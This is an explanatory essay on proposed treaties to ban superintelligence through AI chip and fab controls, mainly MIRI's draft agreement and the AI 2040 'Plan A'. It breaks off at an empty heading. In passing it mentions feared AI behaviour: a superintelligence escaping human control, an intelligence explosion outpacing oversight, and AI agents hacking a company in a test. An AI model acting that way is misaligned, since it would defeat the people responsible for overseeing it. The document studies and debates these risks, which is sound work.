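# A global treaty banning superintelligence and the problem of dismantling advanced chip factories

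## Superintelligence, AI chips and the factories that make them

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI that far exceeds the best humans at essentially all mental tasks. Nobody has built it, but several leading AI companies say they are trying to. Some scientists and campaigners want governments to ban it worldwide by treaty, and their proposals mostly rely on controlling AI chips, which are processors specialised for training and running AI models. Very few companies can make these chips. A treaty could leave the chip factories running and have inspectors track the chips, or it could put the factories out of use.

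### The argument over a ban

The best-known appeal for a ban is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, launched in October 2025. Its signatories' fears range from economic obsolescence and the loss of civil liberties to human extinction. They want superintelligence prohibited until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it "safely and controllably", and strong public support for doing so. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000 signatures. The signatories include Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

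In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026), who runs ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban, gives the reasoning behind such appeals. Engineers grow an AI model from data with enormous amounts of computation, rather than writing it line by line like ordinary software, and they cannot read the result. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has put the share that researchers understand at about three per cent. If such a system could overpower any country's security forces and had goals of its own, nobody could control it. Miotti argues for a treaty, and not just better laboratories, because even if one scientist found a way to make superintelligence safe, nothing would stop a rival company or country from building it without that method.

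Some people who think superintelligence is dangerous still oppose a ban, because the world would give up whatever later models might have done for medicine and science. Nobody knows at what level of ability AI becomes uncontrollable, so a ban with any safety margin has to halt development well short of it. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is firmly in favour of stopping but acknowledges that preventing superintelligence for decades "essentially amounts to stopping AI research and development entirely". Other critics worry about who would gain power, since whoever licenses large-scale computing decides who may build AI. Several writers cited in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) expect licensing to shut out competitors and let big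 companies capture their regulators.

Others accept the danger but would rather slow down than stop. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, says developers must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight, and wants to work with rival labs on shared measures for pacing progress. That position makes sense only if researchers can learn to control stronger systems as they go, and Miotti sees no sign that they can.

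No treaty banning superintelligence exists, and as of December 2026 the technology is moving quickly. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra top the capabilities index of Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Epoch's staff tried both models on their own work and that neither met the standard they set for an employee. The strongest models' ability to carry out cyberattacks already alarms governments. Anthropic held its Mythos model back from wide release in April for that reason, and over the summer AI agents hacked the company Hugging Face during a test run by OpenAI. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026), writing as head of the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the calls for control that followed at the United Nations in September but asked for binding measures, which governments there did not adopt. The same week, lawmakers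 in Washington unveiled a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*), though such a law would bind only one country.

### What it takes to train a model

An AI model consists largely of parameters, numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Developers first pretrain the model on huge amounts of text. They then use reinforcement learning, in which, according to Kaplan, the model learns to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant. Running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task is called inference.

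All of this is arithmetic, and researchers count it in FLOP (floating-point operations). One FLOP is one addition or multiplication. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* adds up pretraining and later fine-tuning to give a single total for each model, and that total measures how large the training run was. (FLOP/s, confusingly, is a speed: how many operations a chip does in a second.)

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Nvidia's A100, a leading AI chip of 2020, performs about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, so a single A100 would need some 53,000 years to do the same work. Even 25,000 of them, roughly the number OpenAI used for GPT-4, would need two years at full speed. xAI used about 100,000 H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, the A100's successor.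 The highest estimate so far for any model is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra of September 2026. Our World in Data finds that the training compute of notable models has grown roughly 4.3-fold a year since 2010.

Chips that share a training run have to exchange data rapidly, so engineers pack them close together. A standard Nvidia rack, a cabinet a little over two metres tall, holds 72 chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so liquid coolant carries it away and large chillers outside the building release it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, will need as much electricity as Seattle and cost $32 billion. The site's rows of cooling equipment are clearly visible in satellite images. Companies could spread a training run over several sites, but Epoch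 AI expects single sites to remain the norm in the near term.

Answering one question takes a tiny fraction of the computation that training took, but OpenAI has about a billion users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in 2025 OpenAI split its computing capacity about evenly between serving them and research and development, including training. Large-scale training and large-scale inference use the same sort of building and much the same chips, so an inspector who finds an AI data centre cannot tell from that alone whether anyone there is breaking a ban.

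### Why the proposals control chips

A ban could restrict researchers, algorithms, data or machines. Most proposals start with the machines, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* gives the standard explanation, which is that computing power has four properties that make it easier to govern. It is detectable, because big data centres are hard to hide. It is excludable, because a chip can only be in one place and governments can keep people from getting it. It is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and work out from their specifications how much computation they can do. Its supply chain is also concentrated in a few firms. Algorithms and trained models, by contrast, are files that anyone who has them can copy for almost nothing.

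In *Chapter 8*, Aguirre (2025) likens large-scale computing to enriched uranium, which is also scarce, expensive and hard to produce. Aguirre argues that chips are in one way easier to manage, because manufacturers can build locks into them. A chip could behave differently depending on where it is, connect only to chips on an approved list, or stop after a set amount of computation until a regulator renews its licence. Most phones already contain related hardware that blocks unapproved system software.

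FLOP are only a proxy for what a model can do, because better algorithms get more ability out of the same arithmetic. In October 2023 a US executive order told companies to report any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, a level that no publicly known model had reached even some months later. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used no more than that. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, inferred that clusters of chips too small for a treaty to monitor may soon be enough to train dangerous models, if they are not already. Another commenter replied that the largest Claude models probably did use more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who similarly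 said that much of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from using computing power more efficiently, and not simply from having more of it.

This weakens the case for hardware controls but doesn't eliminate it. The largest training runs are still growing, and they still need data centers the size of the one in Abilene. But a fixed limit on chips would become less effective each year, so governments would have to keep lowering it or restrict research on algorithms too. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* recommends legal limits on research as well as chip controls, and suggests making it illegal to publish some of that research.

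### From a design to a data centre

An AI chip begins as a design. Nvidia is the best-known designer, but Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei also design AI chips. Grunewald and Phenicie report in *How AI Chips Are Made* that designing a cutting-edge chip takes a year or longer. Designers follow a factory's specifications for one manufacturing process, so they cannot easily take a finished design to a different manufacturer.

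Few chip designers make their own chips. Most send their designs to a fab, a factory that makes computer chips. AI chips require a leading-edge fab, one able to make the most advanced generation of chips. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of the world's AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Most of TSMC's plants are in Taiwan, and it is investing in others in Arizona, Japan and Germany.

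A fab makes chips on wafers, discs of very pure silicon that are usually 300 millimetres across and yield many chips each. Machines lay down a thin layer of material on the wafer and cover it with a light-sensitive coating. A lithography machine projects a pattern onto the coating from a photomask, which serves as a stencil. Developing the coating leaves gaps in it, and etching cuts through those gaps into the layer below. The fab then washes off the remaining coating and begins the next layer. Repeating this many times builds the transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, and then the metal wiring that connects them. The whole process has hundreds of steps, and contamination at any of them can spoil a chip.

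Printing the finest chip patterns requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that print with it, which makes ASML the tightest bottleneck in the chip supply chain. Each machine weighs at least 165 tons, costs hundreds of millions of dollars and prints features smaller than a virus.

The processor needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to become a full AI chip, because it can work only as fast as its data arrive. HBM consists of up to 16 memory chips stacked on top of one another, and most of it comes from three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. According to Silicon Almanac's *Chips on chips*, an ordinary memory module has 64 data wires and an HBM stack has 2,048, which lets the stack move 40 times as much data. A circuit board cannot carry that many wires, so the memory has to go into the same package as the processor, less than a tenth of a millimetre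 away, on a slab of silicon wiring. TSMC also does this joining, which is known as advanced packaging. An H100 has six memory stacks around its processor.

Finished chips are mounted on circuit boards, which go into servers, which go into racks in a data centre. The companies that use this hardware often don't own it. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of theirs and rent the rest from firms such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, so a treaty's register of chip owners would not show which company was training which model.

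Production can grow only as fast as the slowest of these steps. Memory was perhaps the main constraint in late 2025, and Chen (2026), in *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain*, found TSMC still short of both advanced fabrication and packaging capacity in July. A treaty could therefore stop the production of new AI chips at several steps besides fabrication. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* estimates that even a technologically advanced country would probably need more than ten years to rebuild the chain elsewhere. China has a head start because Huawei turned to a separate manufacturing chain after US export controls restricted its access to TSMC. Huawei's processors made up roughly 6 per cent of AI chips in 2025. Its data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest,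 SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

### Inspect the chips or dismantle the fabs

If governments agreed on a ban, they could enforce it with the fabs still open. TSMC would go on making AI chips, inspectors would register each one as it left the plant, and buyers could install it only in a monitored facility, meaning a declared data centre where inspectors can check which chips are present and what they are doing. Checking what chips are doing is harder than counting them. It requires chip-use verification, which means methods for telling permitted from forbidden work without reading everything a chip processes. According to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, present chips require someone in the building to take measurements, whereas chips designed for verification might allow remote checks. Only a working leading-edge fab can make these more secure chips, which is a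 reason to keep the fabs.

Governments could instead dismantle the fabs, so that nobody could make new AI chips. Dismantling may mean closing a plant, converting it to other products, removing its machines or destroying it, and a government could reverse some of these much sooner than others. The advantage of dismantling is a longer breakout time, which is the time a state abandoning the ban would need to build superintelligence. A state that expelled the inspectors from a working fab would have a supply of new chips from that day on. Without fabs, it would have only its share of the existing chip stock (all the AI chips already made) and would need years to rebuild.

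New chips matter so much because they quickly outnumber old ones. Emberson calculates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, roughly 70 per cent of it is less than a year old. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, the chip company Broadcom shipped Google-designed processors totalling 2 million H100-equivalents, more than the roughly 1.7 million OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

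Stopping that flow would not remove the millions of chips already in data centres, which better algorithms will make more useful to anyone who breaks the ban. So a treaty that dismantled the fabs would still need inspectors in data centres. It would also affect much more than AI, because TSMC makes smartphone chips too. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* suggests stopping the production of AI chips while letting the plants make other kinds under supervision. The lithography machines would stay in place, and the ban would last only as long as governments let the supervisors in.

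## The draft treaty of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

Researchers have drafted treaties against superintelligence, but governments have not negotiated one. Miotti (2023) wrote an early draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, while working at the AI company Conjecture. Its main rule is a worldwide cap on the computation used to develop any AI system. States would prohibit developing, deploying, possessing or using a system that took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to develop. Developers of systems between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to show that they follow safeguards such as risk assessments and outside audits. The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap, which Miotti expected them to lower as algorithms improved.

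Even in 2023 this would have been drastic. GPT-4, which OpenAI released that March, took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so any country that joined would have had to stop people from using it. Miotti also left most of the enforcement for later. States would report the locations of their own large concentrations of chips and negotiate in good faith about an agency to check the reports.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, has since worked out enforcement in much more detail. In November 2025 four members of its Technical Governance Team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains a draft treaty with the same 10²⁴ cap and fifteen articles, each with a commentary. They offer the draft as an example for diplomats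 to rework and call their numbers best guesses.

An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. It set the same limits but gave enforcement to a new world agency, whose 15-member council would decide most questions by majority vote. The November draft put the United States and China in charge instead. MIRI has not changed the substance since. Scher and colleagues republished the main text, with the same limits, in a 2026 conference volume, and MIRI's list of its research up to September 2026 includes no newer draft.

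### Two countries with a veto

Article III gives control of the agreement to an Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China. The council could admit other members later, and it acts only when all its members agree. A Coalition Technical Body does the daily work of tracking chips and checking compliance, and either country can veto what it does. In an emergency, the body's director can change the limits at once, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Scher and colleagues gave the two countries this control because they lead in AI and no agreement could work without them.

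The vetoes weaken the inspections. Article X lets any party request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspicious site, and the host country must open the site within 24 hours of the council's approval. Since approval takes consensus, the United States or China could block an inspection on its own soil. Under the earlier version, a majority of the 15 council members could have overruled them. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to insist on checking each other with their own intelligence agencies anyway, and each would promise not to interfere with the other's satellites and sensors. But if American intelligence found signs of a secret Chinese project, the United States could not send inspectors to confirm it without China's consent.

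Other countries would have even less say. Amendments take effect as soon as the council agrees on them (Article XIV), so members could be bound by rules they never voted on.

### The limits on training

Article I bars every party from building superintelligence or letting anyone build it within its borders. Article II defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that ability, so the draft treats any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

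Article IV bans training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, or training an existing model further with more than 10²³ FLOP. Before any run above 10²² FLOP, the developer must show the Coalition Technical Body its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only techniques from an approved list. The body can examine the model during training and order a pause if the model's abilities look worrying. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no permission.

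Training Grok 4 took about 500 times the computation allowed for new models, and training GPT-6 Astra took nearly a thousand times the limit. Even DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model known for its cheap training, took three times the limit. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft puts the number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP at about 30 as of 2025. Unlike Miotti's treaty, the MIRI draft would let people keep using all of these models. Developers have released many large models for anyone to download, and no treaty could recall the copies. The separate limit on further training is meant to stop people from making those copies much more capable.

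MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* argues for low limits on computation because nobody knows how much it takes to reach dangerous abilities. Scher and colleagues would rather limit the abilities themselves, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. They also wanted a margin for better algorithms. This margin means banning some models that they think would be safe with the algorithms of 2025, though the draft allows exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars. They point out that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also set limits below what countries already had, and made them scrap dozens of warships.

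### The sixteen-chip rule

To stop people from training models in secret, Article V requires any group of chips totaling more than 16 H100-equivalents to be kept in a monitored facility. Chips count as a group if they are in the same place, if fast connections link them, or if they work on the same task. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000. A well-funded university laboratory might own that many, but very few individuals would.

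The choice of 16 depends on how long an illegal training run would take. An H100 can perform 989 × 10¹² operations a second (989 TFLOP/s) on 16-bit numbers, a common format in AI. In practice chips spend some of their time waiting for data, so suppose they achieve 40 per cent of that speed. Sixteen of them would then manage

16 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP a second.

At that rate, reaching 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or five years. With 2025 algorithms, the resulting model would be no better than those people can already download. Scher and colleagues get two years because they make assumptions that favour the cheat, namely that it uses 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast, and achieves 50 per cent of full speed.

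| Computation | What the draft does at this level | Time on 16 H100s (16-bit, 40%) | Time on 16 H100s (8-bit, 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Monitoring begins | 18 days | 7 days |
| 10²³ FLOP | Bans further training of existing models | 6 months | 10 weeks |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Bans training of new models | 5 years | 2 years |

The rule is much less useful against further training. Someone with 16 unregistered chips could download a powerful model and train it past the 10²³ limit within months.

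Small clusters are also hard to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate data centres with 10,000 H100-equivalents, are unsure about 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100. Article V gives countries 120 days to register every cluster above the limit and bring it into a monitored facility, but the timetable in the draft's appendix allows two years for clusters of 16 to 100 chips. Large data centres could stay where they are. Owners would keep their chips, but those with small clusters might have to move them to a bigger site and use them remotely.

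A determined group could also spread one training run over many clusters, each too small to require registration. Robi Rahman, a member of the MIRI team, simulated this and found that such a run could exceed every limit enacted or proposed. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its conference papers, exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the draft's cap, would take under $4 billion of hardware, which a government or a large company could afford. Rahman recommends chip tracking, whistleblower programmes and limits on unregistered hardware. The draft provides for whistleblowers, but for loose chips it commits governments only to "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales.

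A data centre with 100,000 H100s could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours. Article VII therefore requires continuous checks on what the chips in monitored facilities are doing, and chips that inspectors cannot check must stay switched off.

### Chip factories and Taiwan

Article VI would keep the fabs open and have inspectors track AI chips through fabrication, packaging, testing and assembly. Inspectors would also monitor the production of high-bandwidth memory. Scher and colleagues expect little disruption to other products because current AI chips are easy to tell from smartphone chips, as they have far more of this memory and special circuits for multiplying matrices. Any plant that inspectors cannot monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The Executive Council could also cap yearly production to keep countries from building up spare capacity that would shorten their breakout time.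 Scher and colleagues considered ending chip production altogether, but did not think a longer breakout time was clearly worth the loss.

The export controls are stricter for chipmaking equipment than for chips. Members could normally sell AI chips to one another as long as the Coalition Technical Body tracked the sale. Selling chipmaking equipment, even between members, would require the consent of both the United States and China, because a lithography machine can make chips for many years, while an AI chip is useful for only a few, and a country might join, build up a chip industry and then leave. Countries outside the agreement could expect to be refused both AI chips and the machines that make them. They would need special authorisation even for other fairly modern chips, including those in smartphones, which gives them a strong reason to join.

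Taiwan, where TSMC is based, is a difficult case because most governments do not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying its nuclear arrangements. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1970 agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, but it considers itself bound by its principles. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects Taiwan's nuclear sites under an agreement with Taiwan and the United States. Taiwan could likewise declare that it accepts the AI agreement and open its chip factories to inspectors.

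That might solve the problem of access, but Taiwan would have much more at stake in its fabs than in its nuclear plants. China, which claims the island, would sit on the council and could veto the delivery of new ASML machines to TSMC. The United States could likewise veto deliveries to fabs in China. Both sides would have to accept that their rival could hold back their chip industry.

The draft requires dismantling only when a country withdraws. The country must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, either place its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment under the council's control or make them permanently inoperable (Article XV). If it then tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, force. But a government that left in order to build superintelligence would have little reason to destroy its own fabs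 first. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, noting that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. One alternative they mention is for the United States and China to install switches that would let each permanently disable the other's chips.

### The ban on some AI research

How long the limits would hold depends on how fast algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. After three years at that rate, a model that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 4 × 10²², and 16 chips could train it in about ten weeks instead of five years. The fall may be much faster. In December 2025 MIRI published *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, about how quickly the computation needed to match abilities that other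 models already have falls. If it fell sixtyfold in a year, the same 16 chips could then train the model in a month.

Governments could keep lowering the limits only until ordinary home computers became powerful enough to train dangerous models. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor such computers, and think it would be wrong to try. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold by itself.

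Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts research into training methods that work outside monitored facilities, more powerful or efficient AI chips, and better ways of making them. The fabs would stay open, but their technology would largely stop advancing. The Coalition Technical Body would decide which research could continue under supervision and which to prohibit, and nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal.

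Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to keep better algorithms from making the treaty's limits ineffective. Their conclusion follows if the halt is meant to last decades, but a short pause might work without research restrictions, at least if algorithms improved no faster than threefold a year.

MIRI's main precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produces it, even outside government. The courts have not settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on it. In September 2025 MIRI published a separate study of how US law, including the First Amendment's protection of free speech, could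 constrain AI rules.

Enforcing the ban would mean monitoring people as well as machines. Under Article IX, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. But some 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice a large secret project, but are less confident about detecting a handful of people trying a different approach to AI on ordinary computers. Scher has since examined more than 20 ways of checking on research, and singles out whistleblower protection as easy to introduce because it needs no new technology.

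### A staged start

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to adopt all this at once. An appendix describes one way governments might work up to it, presented as a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. Each would also start tracking its own AI chips. Next, they would set up secure lines between senior officials, tell each other every year about their most important AI systems, and give notice of major training runs. In the third stage, they would negotiate binding limits and test ways to verify them, and the full agreement would come in the fourth. The last two stages would be for working out how to build superintelligence safely and then building it.

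This differs from the earlier version, which advised against starting with smaller steps because the situation was already out of control. The gradual route is closer to how arms control has developed in the past, and its first steps require little of either government. But the scenario has no dates, and AI companies could keep buying chips and training larger models in the meantime.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), written by one of the draft's four authors, examines what could go wrong during such a delay. Hardware could spread to more places, algorithms could improve, and developers could release dangerous models. Barnett warns that governments may not be able to tell when it has become too late for restraint. The paper recommends cheap measures that would keep restraint possible, such as tracking chips now.

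### The length of the halt and the risk of abuse

The agreement has no end date, and Scher and colleagues say the halt could last decades. They would lift it once researchers had a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. Experts would also have to agree that the methods work for superintelligence. Development would then resume in a single project under global monitoring.

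Some people would prefer a shorter pause. Scher and colleagues reply that five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and that governments could always end a long halt early. Some AI companies hope to shorten the wait by having AI do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues call this an irresponsible gamble, because people would have to trust or control the AIs doing the research before anyone had solved alignment. Their point about ending the halt early is less convincing, because the United States and China could each veto any relaxation of the limits, however good the evidence of safety became. The other would then have to choose between waiting and withdrawing.

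The same concentration of power makes the draft open to abuse. Governments would monitor scientists and large computing facilities, and read the code and data for many training runs. Scher and colleagues accept that an authoritarian government could misuse these powers, but consider the alternative worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, between one and ten people might hold more power than any government. This comparison matters only if someone could control a superintelligence, which they think unlikely with present methods. They also suggest safeguards, including narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries, although the draft currently gives the final say to two countries, one of which is a one-party state.

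### Progress without new training

The draft mostly limits training, but companies can get more out of AI in other ways, such as spending more computation on each answer during inference. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argued that rapid growth in this kind of computing could derail AI regulation based on training computation. Scher and colleagues saw early signs of the shift but thought their limits would probably still be sufficient if governments adopted them soon.

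A greater difficulty is that AI models may do the research that Article VIII forbids. According to Scher and colleagues, the models that existed in August 2025 did not obviously seem capable of advancing AI research very far. In a July 2026 letter, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to prepare to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, interprets the letter as claiming that those companies are close to fully automating AI research.

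If they are right, the draft has a gap, because it lets people keep running existing models in monitored facilities, and interviewing a few thousand human researchers would not reveal what those models were working on. Inspectors would have to check how people were using the models, not only whether anyone was training a new one. Scher and colleagues consider that much harder, and warn that it may become impossible if models improve much further before an agreement takes effect.

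## AI 2040: Plan A and the inspection of chips and fabs

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2040*, a plan that depends on checking how people use AI chips. It describes, year by year, how the United States and China might agree to slow AI down and inspect each other's data centres. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, and five co-authors call this Plan A because they recommend it, though they don't predict it. Their previous scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in human extinction or in rule by the few people who controlled superintelligence. In the new one, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

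Plan A is a slowdown, so it permits much that a ban would stop. Companies would keep training better models, fabs would keep making AI chips, and both countries would build more data centres. The two governments would prohibit an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve faster than people can follow. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the governments would cap AI capabilities, raise the cap together in the early 2030s, and hold it in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts. Vast numbers of these AIs would then work on alignment inside guarded data centres. If that work failed, the hold could continue indefinitely, according to 80,000 Hours' interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

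Kokotajlo prefers this to a complete shutdown mainly because he expects any shutdown to collapse eventually, and companies would then race again at full speed. He might support a shutdown if he became convinced that governments could maintain one for decades. Alexander points out that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026, but also that it and its predecessor had held for a few decades.

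### From the fab to the monitored data centre

Under Plan A, both governments would tell chip designers and manufacturers to supply only licensed customers, and would post auditors in the fabs to check that they complied. Buyers would have to register, and would need permission to resell. The chips would go to monitored facilities, which Alexander calls whitesites, where each country's auditors could inspect the other's machines. Any site that trained models would have to publish basic facts, such as the size of its training runs, and prove that it was running the code it claimed.

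Alexander considers the fab stage easy, since only a few factories can make AI chips and all of them are in the United States, China or countries that depend on one of the two. There are few enough sites to inspect, but counting their chips accurately takes some care. Some chips on every wafer are faulty, so an auditor who knew only how many wafers went in would have to rely on the fab's report of how many good chips came out. If 80 of every 100 chips worked and the fab reported 79, it could divert 1.25 per cent of its working chips without leaving a gap in the wafer records. Auditors would therefore need to watch the testing of chips and the destruction of rejects. They could also check the totals against memory makers' sales, because every AI chip needs its own stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and a fab hiding processors would need undeclared memory to go with them.

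Most of this counting could happen during testing and packaging, away from the lithography machines and process settings that TSMC most wants to protect. That would make it a little easier for Taiwan to accept Chinese auditors, though it would still be a lot to ask.

Each country would also be able to shut off the other's newest chips. Designers could make these chips work only while they keep receiving a code from the rival country. Some politicians may distrust this technical mechanism, so Kokotajlo's team adds a cruder one. The United States would build its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, and China would build its own in a country such as Canada. If the deal broke down, each side could seize the other's new sites without firing missiles at the other's home territory, though the staff would probably wreck the chips before anyone arrived. Neither side could seize the older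 data centres, so both countries would fall back to roughly the computing power they had before the deal.

In an interview for 80,000 Hours, Luisa Rodriguez put to Kokotajlo an objection from the researcher Tom Davidson. A country that destroyed a cheater's chips would expect to lose its own in return. By the 2030s that loss could ruin its economy, so it might tolerate the cheating. Kokotajlo agreed that this could happen if the danger seemed moderate. The race would then resume with far more chips than before the deal. Davidson's alternative is to let algorithms improve but stop the growth in computing power, and Kokotajlo said he would be very happy with a version that banned new data centres. Fabs would then have few customers for AI chips except owners replacing old ones, so this version comes close to ending production without closing any plant.

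### The claim to account for 98.5 per cent of chips

Auditors in the fabs can do nothing about AI chips that already exist. According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could track down 98.5 per cent of these chips. The estimate is based on most of them being in huge data centres, which are hard to hide, and on investigators tracing the rest through the customer records of Nvidia, TSMC and other suppliers. Kokotajlo puts the share of useful computing power in large data centres at about 99 per cent.

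The second step assumes that investigators can use sales records to locate the chips, but those records show the first buyer, and smugglers buy from later owners. The investigators also need a reliable total to subtract from, and each government would control its own chipmakers' records. Huawei made roughly 6 per cent of the world's AI chips in 2025. If China understated that output by a quarter, the error alone would equal the missing 1.5 per cent.

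Alexander also applies the figure to each country separately, saying that the United States could be confident of seeing at least 98.5 per cent of China's chips. This doesn't follow from a worldwide estimate. If China owned a tenth of the world's chips and all the missing ones were Chinese, 15 per cent of China's chips would be missing.

Even 1.5 per cent may be a lot of hardware. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so a country hiding 1.5 per cent would have 3 million, well above the 1.7 million that OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The scenario's section on cheating assumes a smaller project, in which the Chinese Communist Party gathers about 500,000 H100-equivalents of smuggled chips beneath a hydroelectric power station. Alexander reports the team's calculation that a country hiding the full 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to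 reach an intelligence explosion. But *Additional research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

Keeping the fabs open would shrink hidden chips as a share of the world's total. If they were 1.5 per cent of the total when the deal began, and the total kept growing 3.3-fold a year, they would be 0.14 per cent two years later. Closing the fabs would leave the share at 1.5 per cent. In a related argument against a shutdown, Kokotajlo says that lawful projects can adjust their speed to stay ahead of a secret one, while a country that has stopped completely can only hope that nobody else is still working.

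But the calculation depends on algorithms, and Plan A would make companies publish almost everything about how they train their models, which a secret project could then read. Kokotajlo answers that Chinese intelligence has probably penetrated the American companies already. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader objected that researchers may find an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. The reader wanted governments to keep such work secret, with Chinese officials stationed in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones. Another reader pointed out that both governments would then know the algorithm, and either could run it in secret.

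Kokotajlo's more general reply to people who fear small covert projects is that if 100,000 hidden chips could reach superintelligence in two years, today's leading companies, with their far greater resources, could do it in months. This is a good argument for Plan A over the present race, but it doesn't help in choosing between Plan A and a stricter treaty, because if so few chips were enough, a hidden project would threaten both.

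### Finding data centres from outside

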